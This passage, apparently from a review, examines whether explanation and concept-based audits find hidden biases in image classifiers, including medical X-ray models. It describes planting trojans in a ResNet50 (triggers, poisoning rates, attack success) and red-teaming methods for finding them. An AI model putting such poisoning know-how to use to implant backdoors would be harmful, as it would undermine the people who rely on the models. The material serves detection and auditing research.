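$$\ell = 1 - D_{JS}(E_{\text{biased}}, E_{\text{normal}})$$

Here $E_{\text{biased}}$ and $E_{\text{normal}}$ are the distributions of explanations from the two kinds of network. The Jensen–Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Real classifiers did not reach this ideal, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, which makes scores for heatmaps and concepts comparable.

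Their concept method was Concept Model Extraction, which predicts concept labels from a network's activations. The third column of the table gives a range because they report results separately for images of the class that carried the signal and images of other classes.

| Images and signal | Concepts, all images | Concepts, images without the signal | Heatmaps, all images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat shapes, square | 0.715 | 0.578–0.645 | 0.799 |
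| Flat shapes, stripe | 0.707 | 0.596–0.618 | 0.831 |
| Flat shapes, noise | 0.744 | 0.650–0.652 | 0.717 |
| 3D shapes, square | 0.595 | 0.532–0.562 | 1.00 |
| 3D shapes, stripe | 0.720 | 0.636–0.653 | 0.996 |
| 3D shapes, noise | 0.569 | 0.566–0.600 | 0.987 |

An imaginary concept method that always reports correctly whether the network has detected the stripe would score 0.750, because it would be right on every image with the stripe and have to guess on the rest. The real method came close to that score on the flat shapes. Even on images without the signal, it usually did better than guessing, although the lowest figure, 0.532, has a margin of up to 0.04 and could be due to chance. Cardozo and colleagues infer that a planted signal can change how a network represents features of unrelated images.

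This finding is real, but Adebayo and colleagues asked a different question. The classifier was trained on explanations from 140 networks, each correctly labelled as biased or normal, and the biased ones all relied on the signal used in the test. The discussion of the results also suggests that the signal was among the concepts the method extracted. The signal was therefore unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the classifier. An engineer with a single knee network has no such collection to train a classifier on. A stricter test would train the classifier on networks biased by squares and stripes, then check whether it recognised networks biased by noise.

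The two papers are compatible if explanations contain traces of a bias that people do not notice. Cardozo and colleagues describe this information as often imperceptible to human users. An auditor could combine many weak traces by majority vote, but errors on explanations from the same network probably coincide, which would limit the gain.

### Triggers that no dataset contains

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted features that, unlike the blur and the tag, may be missing altogether from an ordinary collection of test images. They argue that no method tied to a dataset can find a trigger absent from it, so heatmaps and unlabelled methods have this problem as much as concept lists do.

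The experimenters planted 12 such failures, called trojans, in a ResNet50 that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. For each one, they chose a trigger and linked it to an unrelated output.

| Kind of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style applied to the whole image | Texture of elephant skin makes it answer "ice cream" | 82–100% |
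| Object that occurs naturally | Fork makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

Half of the patches and styles worked on any image, and the other half only on images of one class. For example, a strawberry patch made the network label a red wolf as a goose. To plant a patch or a style, the researchers altered one training image in 3,000. To plant a natural object, they relabelled about one training image in 1,500, choosing images that already contained the object. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would probably not have revealed the 12 serious faults.

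The researchers first tested 16 heatmap methods on images in which the patch was visible, an advantage that a real auditor would lack. Most of the methods struggled to locate the patch better than an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture without using the network. Only one method, which covers parts of the image and measures how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector.

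Casper and colleagues then tested nine feature synthesis methods, seven existing and two new, which need no image containing the trigger. The simplest version starts from a random patch, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the score for "cicada", adjusts the pixels to raise that score, and repeats. If the network has learned that forks mean cicadas, the patch may come to resemble a fork. Other versions adjust the internal code of an image generator, which keeps the result closer to a recognisable picture.

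A study with 1,000 participants tested whether people could recognise the triggers from the methods' results. Each of the nine methods was shown to 100 people, and another 100 saw the results of all nine together. For each trojan, participants chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method brought the success rate above 50%, and none worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine gave the best average, though not by a statistically significant margin. Pictures of what activated individual units inside the network helped less than pictures made for the output, perhaps because the network uses many units at once to recognise a trigger.

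In the follow-up report, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), participants using the best of the earlier methods chose the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, about 42% did recognise it. Even this figure overstates how well the methods would find unknown biases, because the right answer was always among the options, so the participants' short list had no coverage gap. The researchers also knew which class each trigger produced and made the pictures for that class, whereas an auditor would have to search all 1,000 classes.

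Synthesised patches can be hard to describe, and even when part of a patch looks like a fork, nobody can be sure that the network is responding to that part. One of the new methods, SNAFUE, therefore looks for natural pictures that produce activations similar to those of the synthetic patch, pastes them into other images, and keeps the pictures that change the network's output. It draws on about 265,000 pictures, some from Broden, but does not need their labels. In a ResNet18 without planted faults, SNAFUE found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope made the network classify the image as "carton". Casper and colleagues attribute this to dataset bias. The network had presumably seen many photographs of cats in boxes.

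Across 5,000 pairs of similar classes, 6.9% of the natural pictures that SNAFUE selected fooled the network on at least half of the images, compared with 10.4% of pictures cut from the target class itself. The search therefore finds unrelated objects that fool the network about two-thirds as often as parts of the target class do. It did much worse on dissimilar classes. When the goal was to make clothing look like traffic objects, only one picture in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the images.

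### Concept vectors made from words

The 2024 competition asked teams to improve on these results and to identify four secret triggers by any means. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four. One refined the synthesis of patches with an image generator. The other, TextCAVs, tested concepts much as TCAV does.

*TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) obtains a concept vector from a word or sentence instead of a set of pictures. The method takes a model such as CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, and trains a linear map from that space to the activations of the audited network. Passing the words "potted plant" through CLIP and the map gives a vector that the auditor can use like one from TCAV. Since nobody has to collect examples, an auditor can test thousands of concepts. For the competition, a language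 model supplied the words.

TextCAVs succeeded, but it had the advantage of a clean network trained on the same classes. It ranked concepts by how much more the trojaned network responded to them than the clean one did. Subtracting the clean network's response removes everything that belongs to the class, so the trigger stands out. The other successful entry also used differences between trojaned and clean networks. An auditor of a hospital's knee network would rarely have a clean network for comparison.

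Nicolson and colleagues also planted a bias that a hospital dataset could plausibly contain. From a large set of chest X-rays, they removed every patient who had a collapsed lung but no support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker, so that everyone with a collapsed lung in the remaining training images also had a device. They tested 5,000 sentences from radiologists' reports as concepts. Of the 50 sentences that most raised the network's score for a collapsed lung, 44 referred to devices and 2 described the condition itself. For a network trained on the full data, the counts were 13 and 28.

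An auditor who saw 44 sentences about tubes would probably become suspicious even without a clean network for comparison. But the method worked because radiologists write about support devices, and they would be unlikely to write about a hospital tag.

### Benchmarks since 2025

More recent tests vary the strength and number of planted biases. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built 130 models with 18 kinds of reliance on visual attributes, without training any of them to be biased. Each model combines two existing detectors, one for an object, such as a bird, and one for an attribute, such as a beach in the background. If the beach is missing, the model lowers its score for "bird" by a set amount. The researchers can therefore choose both the bias and its strength. Because the bias does not develop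 inside a network during training, the benchmark is better suited to testing methods that study outputs than methods that use concept vectors.

Li and colleagues tested an agent that has no fixed set of concepts. A language model proposes an attribute, creates or edits pictures to test it, and revises its guess if the scores do not fit. The agent's descriptions predicted the tested models' behaviour less well when those models relied less on the attribute. They were also less accurate for unusual biases, such as an apron detector's stronger response to aprons on men. Li and colleagues think the language model's own expectations limited the hypotheses it considered.

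Two biases at once were harder still to find. When a model needed both attributes, such as a bench that was wooden and on a beach, the agent found both in four of five models. When either attribute was enough, it found both in only one of five. The agent probably stopped once it had a satisfactory explanation. An auditor who finds one bias might also stop there, since she would have little reason to look for a second cue that the network can fall back on.

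*Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) tests explanations by whether they help to repair a network. The researchers plant an artefact, use the explanation to remove its influence, and measure accuracy on images in which the artefact no longer predicts the class. Four competing methods did worst when the artefact was spread across the image in horizontal or dotted patterns. In those cases, the repaired networks were no more accurate than the unrepaired ones.

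Signals without a clear location seem harder for many methods. TCAV failed on blur, and feature synthesis failed on styles. However, the concept method in Cardozo and colleagues' test did best on noise when the shapes were flat.

### How planted biases differ from natural ones

Planted biases are usually strong. Adebayo and colleagues kept only networks that followed the planted signal more than 85% of the time, and Casper and colleagues warn that trojans tend to create such strong associations that finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. A natural signal often predicts the label only partly. In the hospitals that Zech and colleagues studied, a network that recognised the hospital system could still improve its predictions by using information from the lungs.

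Experimenters also tend to plant things they can name, and Casper and colleagues deliberately chose objects that the public would recognise. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists watermarks, background textures and colour casts among the signals that image networks often use. These include the diffuse kinds that were poorly detected in the planted tests, and some of them have no obvious name. Benchmarks made of forks and smileys therefore provide little evidence about whether audits can find biases that people have no word for.

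A pasted tag is correlated with the bones in the image only through the label, because the researchers decided which patients would get it. A real tag is also correlated with the hospital's scanner, the age of its patients and how ill they are, so an audit could wrongly attribute its effect to more of the listed concepts. Tests with planted biases may therefore underestimate how often audits identify the wrong concept. The chest X-ray experiment is more realistic in this respect, because Nicolson and colleagues selected real patients instead of altering their images.

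Planted biases are in some ways harder to find than real ones. Nobody would guess that a network labels images containing a fork as cicadas, whereas an experienced radiologist might well suspect a hospital tag before running any test. A method that fails one of these benchmarks may therefore still be useful in practice, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. But the failure gives an auditor reason to plant a signal in a copy of her own network and try the method on it before she relies on a report that finds no biases.

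The "normal" networks in these experiments have no planted bias, but they may still be biased. In the chest X-ray network that Nicolson and colleagues trained on the full data, 13 of the 50 leading sentences for a collapsed lung referred to support devices. That could be noise from the gradients or from the map between the two models, or the network could have learned to use the devices anyway.

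## Biases found in medical and other working systems

Researchers have also found biases that nobody planted. The biases came from images that hospitals and websites had collected for other purposes, so there was no list of known biases to check the findings against. In most cases, researchers trained the models themselves, but they used standard methods and images of real patients. Whether a concept audit could have caught such a bias depends on what the model relied on and whether anybody had labelled it.

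### Hip fractures and the scanner

A hip X-ray contains information about how the hospital took it. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, measured how much of this information a classifier can learn. They ran about 23,600 hip X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs and used the resulting features to train classifiers for 20 variables: fracture, five patient variables (such as age or a recent fall), and 14 variables describing the hospital's procedures (such as the scanner or the priority of the order).

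The image classifiers' area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing, was 1.00 for predicting which scanner model was used but only 0.78 for predicting fracture. The hospital variables alone predicted fracture better than the image did, with an AUC of 0.89.

To find out what the fracture classifier was using, the researchers paired each X-ray that showed a fracture with one that did not, and matched the two more and more closely.

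| How the pairs were chosen | AUC for fracture |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Similar on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

On the most closely matched pairs, the classifier did no better than guessing. Badgeley and colleagues conclude that its accuracy came mainly from the patient and hospital variables. Because the last step added all the hospital variables at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from the scanner. They repeated the test on another team's hip-fracture network, and its AUC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on, so the bias is not inevitable. The weaker classifier's features came from a network trained on everyday photographs, which may have left it little to use besides the differences between scanners and patients.

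Broden has no category for the machine that took a picture. But the hospital had recorded the scanner used for every X-ray, so an auditor could have added the missing labels from those records. A radiologist still would not have known from the scanner's name what to look for in the image.

A doctor who doesn't know that a model's score partly reflects the patient's history may count the same evidence twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with a formula that treats the history and the score as independent. The formula reached an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model trained on both together.

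### COVID-19 models that recognised where an image came from

Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect COVID-19 using positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays from scientific figures and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single American hospital. Their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

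The researchers used heatmaps to see which regions mattered. They also trained a generator to make negative X-rays resemble the positive set, and the reverse. The generator changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease. But it also altered the brightness of the image borders and the laterality markers, the letters that show the patient's left or right side.

They then edited X-rays by hand to check these findings. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image multiplied the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 by about a million and divided the positive image's odds by about 280. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these swaps lowered the positive image's score as much, but four raised the negative image's score more, so the network was also very sensitive to some other patches. Moving a negative patient's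 shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tend to appear in the positive set, multiplied the predicted odds by about 700.

The negative images came with labels for 14 conditions, none of which describes a marker or shoulder position, so an audit that used them would have had no labels for either feature. The positive images also contained arrows and other annotations that appeared in no other source. An auditor who tested the network on ordinary hospital X-rays would have had no examples of the arrows to label.

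Testing a model at a new hospital is a common safeguard, but it catches only the shortcuts that stop working there. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in both their datasets. A model that used either could keep some of its accuracy at a new hospital without recognising the disease.

Marks added to a picture have also misled classifiers outside medicine. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports an image classifier that relied on a photographer's tag. The title refers to Hans, a horse that seemed to understand human language but was relying on the facial expressions of the people who questioned him, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts. Adding a label for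 the tag would let a concept-based audit test for the classifier's bias.

### Race in medical images

A patient's race is a harder case because networks can predict it from images in which doctors see no sign of it. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. On three collections of chest X-rays, the AUC was between 0.97 and 0.99 for Asian, Black and White patients. It was at least 0.91 when they tested a network on a different collection from the one it was trained on. Networks also predicted race from chest CT scans (AUC 0.87–0.96) and mammograms (0.81).

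The researchers then tested possible explanations by predicting race from a recorded variable without the image, or by removing information from the image.

| Possible explanation | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | Density and age alone | 0.61 |
| Disease | Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body size, no image | 0.64–0.65 |
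| Bone density | Images with the brightest pixels capped | 0.95–0.96 |
| Fine detail | Images reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | above 0.95 |
| Image quality | Images with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Image quality | Blurred images | 0.64–0.72 |

Body size, breast density and disease predicted race far less well than the images did. Capping the brightest pixels, where bone appears, made almost no difference to the networks' accuracy. The networks also remained accurate on images filtered to keep only fine texture, even though the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that these were X-rays. Accuracy stayed high within a single hospital and on a single type of equipment.

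The 14 disease labels, which include "support devices" and "no finding", are the ready-made concept set for these X-rays. Together they predicted race only slightly better than chance, so a concept audit limited to them could have explained very little of what the networks used to predict race.

In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) divided each chest X-ray into nine squares. Removing any one square left the AUC for distinguishing White patients from others at 0.90 or 0.91. A network trained on one square alone reached 0.88 with the top middle square and 0.60 with the bottom middle one, so the information is spread widely but unevenly across the image.

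These tests show that the networks can work without any one of the cues, but the networks may still use each cue when it is present. Gichoya and colleagues note that some bone may have remained visible after they capped the bright pixels. One result in their table is lower, an AUC of 0.75 after training on data in which the groups had equal distributions of disease. This could mean that patterns of disease do contribute, or that balancing the data left too few images for training.

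Many hospitals record patients' race, so an auditor could fit a concept activation vector for it. But in 2022, Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate which visible pattern in medical images carried information about race. That pattern is the clearest known candidate for a concept that people have no word for.

Later work has named some of the image features that can reveal a patient's race. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in grey levels rather than anatomy. They used counts of the pixels at each brightness, which discard all information about position. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that these counts alone are enough to predict race. They also cite a 2024 study by Lotter, which identified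 technical settings, such as the X-ray view, as major contributors to the signal. Lotter's finding is compatible with the earlier result for single hospitals, because one hospital can use several views.

### Generated images that experts describe

A panel of experts can look for concepts that are not on any existing list. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator alongside a classifier, so that the classifier would respond to a generated copy of an image as it did to the original. They then varied the generator's internal settings one at a time and selected those that most often changed the classifier's predicted probability by more than 0.15. Varying each selected setting produced a series of images in which one attribute grew or shrank. Engineers, social scientists and a medical specialist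 viewed these images and discussed what had changed and why it might matter.

They describe three attributes that affected a chest X-ray classifier's prediction of whether a patient was Black. More conspicuous bones raised the prediction, while larger upper lungs and higher collarbones lowered it. The panel considered the last two likely confounders. Collarbones appear higher in X-rays taken at the bedside with a portable machine, so the classifier may have used their position to infer how the image was taken. But the panel had expected more bedside images among Black patients, which would have made higher collarbones raise the prediction. They suggest that the training set may have had an unusual mix of patients. The bone finding doesn't contradict Gichoya and colleagues' test, since a network can use bones when they are visible and other cues when they are not.

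The method also found cues that a clinical list would be unlikely to include. A classifier that predicted low haemoglobin from photographs of the eye gave higher scores when the generator added eyeliner. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and the same change raised a prediction that the patient was female, so the panel suspected that the classifier was using makeup as a proxy for sex. Eyeliner has an ordinary name and is visible in the photographs, so people could have labelled it if it had been on the list.

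Experts' descriptions still need checking. A chest X-ray's exposure affected a classifier's prediction of abnormality, but the paper reports in one place that overexposure raised it and in another that underexposure did. Lang and colleagues stress that their method suggests hypotheses and does not establish causes. The method also needs fairly uniform images and can struggle with skin photographs taken from different angles and in different light.

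For some attributes, the experts could see the image change but could not clearly describe or explain it. This is direct evidence that specialists lack words for some attributes, even when the changes are isolated and animated for them. An auditor looking at unedited X-rays would have much less help.

### Whether diagnostic models use race

The traces of race that a network learns to detect when trained to predict race may not help a network diagnose disease. Banerjee and colleagues froze a network trained to detect disease and trained only a new final layer to predict race. The AUC was 0.86 for Black patients. Sutariya and Petersen did a similar test in 2026 and got only 0.64. They used only frontal X-rays, included one image per patient and varied the images during training, as earlier work had recommended for reducing bias. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the later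 test also included Hispanic patients and had the same number of positive cases of each disease in every group.

Neither figure proves that the diagnosis depends on race, since a network may retain information that does not affect its output. Sutariya and Petersen's review of earlier work describes disease models whose features revealed about as much about race as those of a network trained on everyday photographs, so training on diagnosis had added little or no information about race. However, MIT News (2024) reports a study in which the models that predicted demographics best also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This pattern would be expected if models used demographic shortcuts, but it is a correlation between models and could have another cause.

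A more recent result suggests that part of the gap arises at the last step of the diagnosis. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) tested nine publicly available chest X-ray encoders, networks that turn an image into features for a classifier. With each encoder, false-positive rates differed significantly by race for at least 12 of 13 findings, but AUC did not differ significantly for any. This can happen if a model ranks patients equally well within each group but gives one group higher scores overall. A single cut-off then produces more false positives in that group.

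The usual fixes made little difference. The median gap in false-positive rates was 0.089 for encoders pretrained on the natural mix of patients and 0.096 for those pretrained on racially balanced data. It was 0.093 for an encoder with random weights, which has learned nothing. The gap can therefore arise without a learned racial feature, although a classifier could still pick up differences in brightness that pass through random weights. Comparing error rates revealed this disparity without a list of visual concepts, but it required records of each patient's race and does not identify the feature responsible.

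An engineer can also try to remove a signal without knowing which pattern carries it. Sutariya and Petersen, for example, cropped each X-ray to a box around the lungs. The benefit was modest. In a second hospital's images, cropping lowered the AUC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.593 and barely changed diagnostic accuracy (from 0.742 to 0.738). In images from the original hospital, it had no effect on how well race could be predicted.

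### Turning a noticed artefact into a label

After someone notices a cue, the auditor still has to find the other images that contain it. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, reduce this work with a procedure that starts from a few examples. In some collections of skin photographs, plasters appear mostly beside harmless lesions, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is harmless. It might then miss a melanoma beside a plaster.

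Experts first review unusual images or features and decide which are artefacts. The researchers then fit a concept activation vector $v$ to separate the few known examples from other images, and give every image $x$ a bias score from its activations $a(x)$:

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = v \cdot a(x)$$

A person checks the images with the highest scores, corrects the labels, and refits the vector. After several rounds, the vector can produce heatmaps that show where the plaster is. Researchers can then use the labels and heatmaps to retrain or correct the network and to test whether it still depends on the artefact. Pahde and colleagues applied this method to skin lesions, images of the digestive tract, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms, and report reducing both natural and planted biases in three types of network.

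The ranking helps to find more images of an artefact that someone has already spotted, so it is an efficient way to fill in missing labels, but it does not reveal an unrelated second bias. Pahde and colleagues also warn that some artefacts, such as slight colour shifts between scanners, have no specific location to mark in an image, and that others overlap with useful information. In a melanoma network, for example, the representation of colour patterns that indicate a lesion may be entangled with natural variation in skin tone.

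### Why published cases do not give a rate

Researchers found each of these biases because they had the information needed to detect it. Badgeley and colleagues had the hospital's records, DeGrave and colleagues could see the markers, and Gichoya and colleagues had patients' own reports of their race. A bias that leaves no record or visible mark is much less likely to be published, however common it is.

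Suppose 20 models rely on visible tags and 200 on traces that nobody can name. If auditors find half of the tags but only one in 50 of the traces, they will report ten cases of tags and four of traces. Tags would then look like the more common problem, although traces are ten times as common. The published cases therefore show that all these gaps can occur in practice, but their proportions are weak evidence of how often each one does.

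The number of models without a known bias is also uncertain. The US Food and Drug Administration had approved 882 medical devices that use AI by May 2024, 671 of them for radiology, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024). The documented failures are few and mostly in research models, so they cannot show what share of those devices has a similar fault.

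Some researchers do publish results showing that a suspected bias was weak or absent. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted race from heart ultrasound less accurately than age or sex, and that these predictions carried over poorly between hospitals. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in one collection of COVID-19 X-rays but not in three others, which medical professionals had curated. Those three collections could still contain other shortcuts. To estimate how often coverage gaps occur, researchers would need to audit a random sample of models and publish every result. Even that estimate would omit biases that none of their methods could detect.

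## Finding concepts in the model's own activations

Researchers found most of the hospital biases because a record or a visible mark gave them something to test. An auditor without such a lead can run the network on many images, look for patterns that recur in its activations, and then work out what each pattern stands for. This reverses the order of Network Dissection and TCAV, which begin with a labelled concept and look for matching activity. The engineer with the knee X-rays would not need anyone to label the hospital tag beforehand. If her network relies on the tag, information about it must pass through the activations, where a good enough search could find it.

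### Splitting image patches into patterns

The simplest way to search for concepts is clustering, which ACE and the method of Grobrügge and colleagues apply to image segments. Clustering puts each segment in a single group, which is awkward when a segment shows two things, such as a tag beside the edge of a bone.

Matrix factorisation allows a patch to contain several patterns in different amounts. Suppose the auditor cuts $n$ patches from her images and records $p$ activations for each, from a layer where activations can't be negative. She arranges them in a table $A$ with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, and looks for two smaller tables whose product comes close to it:

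$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0, \quad W \ge 0$$

Each of the $r$ columns of $W$ is one pattern of activations, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the $r$ patterns in one patch. The auditor chooses $r$. Since no entry can be negative, the patterns can't cancel each other out, so each one often matches something recognisable. To identify a pattern, she looks at the patches that contain the most of it.

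### Ranking patterns by the network's mistakes

Factorisation finds patterns for bones as readily as for tags, so the auditor still has to decide which ones are biases. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, rank the patterns using the network's mistakes. If the network calls a severely arthritic knee mild despite the signs of disease, the spurious cue is probably missing. If it calls a mild knee severe, the cue is probably present and caused the error.

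For each mistake, the method works out how the activations $a$ would have to change to make the correct answer more likely. It takes one step in that direction and leaves the network's weights alone. With $h$ for the rest of the network, $y$ for the correct label, $L$ for the loss and $d$ for the size of the step, the new activations are

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(h(a), y)$$

The method then expresses $a$ and $a'$ as amounts of the $r$ patterns. Let $q_k$ be the share of images in which pattern $k$ is present before the step, and $q'_k$ the share after it. With FN for images of the class that the network missed and FP for images it wrongly put in the class, the bias score is

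$$S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\left(q'_k - q_k\right)_{\text{FN}} + \left(q_k - q'_k\right)_{\text{FP}}\right]$$

The score would be 0.8 if, after the step, the share of missed severe cases containing the tag pattern rose from 0% to 80% and the share of false alarms containing it fell from 100% to 20%.

Vitry and colleagues tested this on three image datasets in which a cue agreed with the label 95% of the time during training. In coloured digits, the cue was colour, and each digit had its own. In Waterbirds, which consists of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, the cue was the background. In CelebA, the network had to tell blond celebrities from others, and the cue was gender.

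On Waterbirds, the patterns worked as intended. The strongest patches of those that scored above 0.55 were, on average, more than 80% background. On CelebA, the flagged patterns were only weakly linked to the known cue, gender. Their mean correlation with it was 0.163, compared with 0.124 for other pairs of patterns and cues.

The researchers then removed the flagged patterns from the activations as the network ran. The table shows accuracy on the worst-served group, the combination of class and cue on which the network did worst.

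| Images | Unchanged network | Flagged patterns removed | Random patterns removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |
| Coloured digits, biased audit images | 31.2% | 23.0% | 11.1% |
| Coloured digits, unbiased audit images | 31.2% | 15.0% | 4.6% |

Removing the patterns helped a lot on Waterbirds and CelebA, though methods that retrain a network with bias labels reach 87–93% on Waterbirds (with a larger network). On the digits, removing the patterns did harm. Vitry and colleagues suggest that the network's representations of colour and shape were entangled, so removing one damaged the other. Deleting a pattern can therefore harm the network even when the pattern is a correct finding.

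The method can also raise false alarms. In networks trained on digits with no colour bias, it flagged an average of 1.4 or 2.1 patterns, depending on the audit images, at the researchers' cut-off score of 0.55. These patterns had almost no correlation with colour. None scored above 0.7, which the researchers take as a sign that the method does not detect biases that aren't there.

### What the audit images must contain

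The gradient method doesn't need bias labels, but it does need correct class labels and images that the network misclassifies. If every severe knee in the engineer's audit set had a tag and no other knee did, a network that relied only on the tag would make no mistakes, and she would have nothing to score. Even with a correlation of 95%, such a network would be wrong on only 50 X-rays in 1,000. Vitry and colleagues found the score less reliable when the audit images had the same bias as the training images, because informative mistakes were rarer. They recommend deliberate stress tests for networks that rarely make mistakes.

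The cue must also appear in the audit images, because the factorisation can't produce a pattern for a cue that is in none of the patches. It doesn't have to be correlated with the label in those images.

The score is also based on the assumption that every missed case has the normal signs of its class, which may not hold in medicine. Some knees with severe arthritis may have no bone spur, and a network that relies on spurs would miss them. The correcting step would then add the spur pattern, so a legitimate sign of arthritis could get a high bias score. A radiologist would have to look at the patches to notice this.

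### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation with ten patterns per class gives a short list. A sparse autoencoder can learn thousands. It is a small network trained to rewrite the activations $a$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuild the activations from that list. With $\hat{a}$ for the rebuilt activations, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{a} - a \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

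The squared term penalises a poor copy. The other term adds up the sizes of the numbers in $z$, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once. A larger $\lambda$ makes $z$ sparser. Another version drops the sum and keeps only the $K$ largest numbers in $z$.

Sparse autoencoders are designed on the assumption that a dataset may contain very many concepts but any one picture or sentence contains few. Their features tend to be more specific than single units in a network, which often respond to several unrelated things and are therefore hard to name. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such features, including "Arabic text" and "citations in scientific papers".

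Researchers name the features after finding them. There are usually too many for people to inspect, so researchers show a language model some texts on which a feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the answer by having a language model mark which new texts contain the proposed concept, then comparing those marks with the feature's values.

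*Discover-then-Name* (2024) builds a concept bottleneck by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features, which requires no labelled images, and then naming the features the autoencoder learns. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues needed a list of concepts before training could begin.

### Biases that ConceptScope found in datasets

*ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for biases in a network's training images. Choi and Lim trained the autoencoder on CLIP's representations of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, wrote a short description of each feature it learned, but the search for biases doesn't use these descriptions.

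ConceptScope first has to separate what defines a class from what merely surrounds it. For an image $x$ of class $y$, it hides the region where feature $c$ is active, or hides everything else, and asks CLIP how well the result matches the class name. With $P$ for CLIP's score, $x_{-c}$ for the image without that region and $x_c$ for the region alone, it averages two ratios over the images of the class:

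$$N = \text{avg}\,\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{-c})}, \qquad S = \text{avg}\,\frac{P(y \mid x_c)}{P(y \mid x)}$$

$N$ is high if the class is hard to recognise without the feature, and $S$ is high if the feature alone is enough to recognise it. Features with an unusually high average of the two, such as a turtle's shell, count as targets, and the rest count as context. A context feature counts as a bias if its mean strength in the class is at least one standard deviation above the mean for all context features.

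ConceptScope found that about 75% of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles were on beaches and only 15% were under water. It also linked mannequins with necklaces and bridegrooms with East Asian settings. In SUN397, a collection of scenes, it linked ice rinks with New York City. Nobody had annotated these associations. On average, ConceptScope reported 2.45 biases per class.

Choi and Lim also tested ConceptScope on known biases by retrieving the ten images in which the suspected cue appeared strongest and counting how many contained it. It scored 100% on Waterbirds and CelebA, as did two competing methods. NICO++, another image dataset, was harder for every method. On three versions of it, with increasingly strong links between class and cue, ConceptScope scored 73–74%, compared with 60–67% for the best competitor.

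These findings are about datasets, and a network trained on photographs of turtles on beaches does not necessarily use the beach to recognise turtles. Choi and Lim examined this more directly by sorting test images by whether the target and bias features were strong or weak. Across 34 networks, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lower when only the target features were strong. Networks that used the surroundings would show this pattern, but photographs without the usual surroundings may also be harder to classify for other reasons.

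The search depends on CLIP as well. If CLIP recognises sea turtles partly by the beach, hiding the beach lowers CLIP's score for "sea turtle", and ConceptScope may count the beach as part of what defines a turtle. Choi and Lim acknowledge that the features can't go beyond what CLIP represents, and they advise training a new autoencoder for medical images. The maps of where a feature occurs in an image are also coarse and less accurate for small objects, which would matter when looking for a hospital tag.

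### Known and unknown concepts

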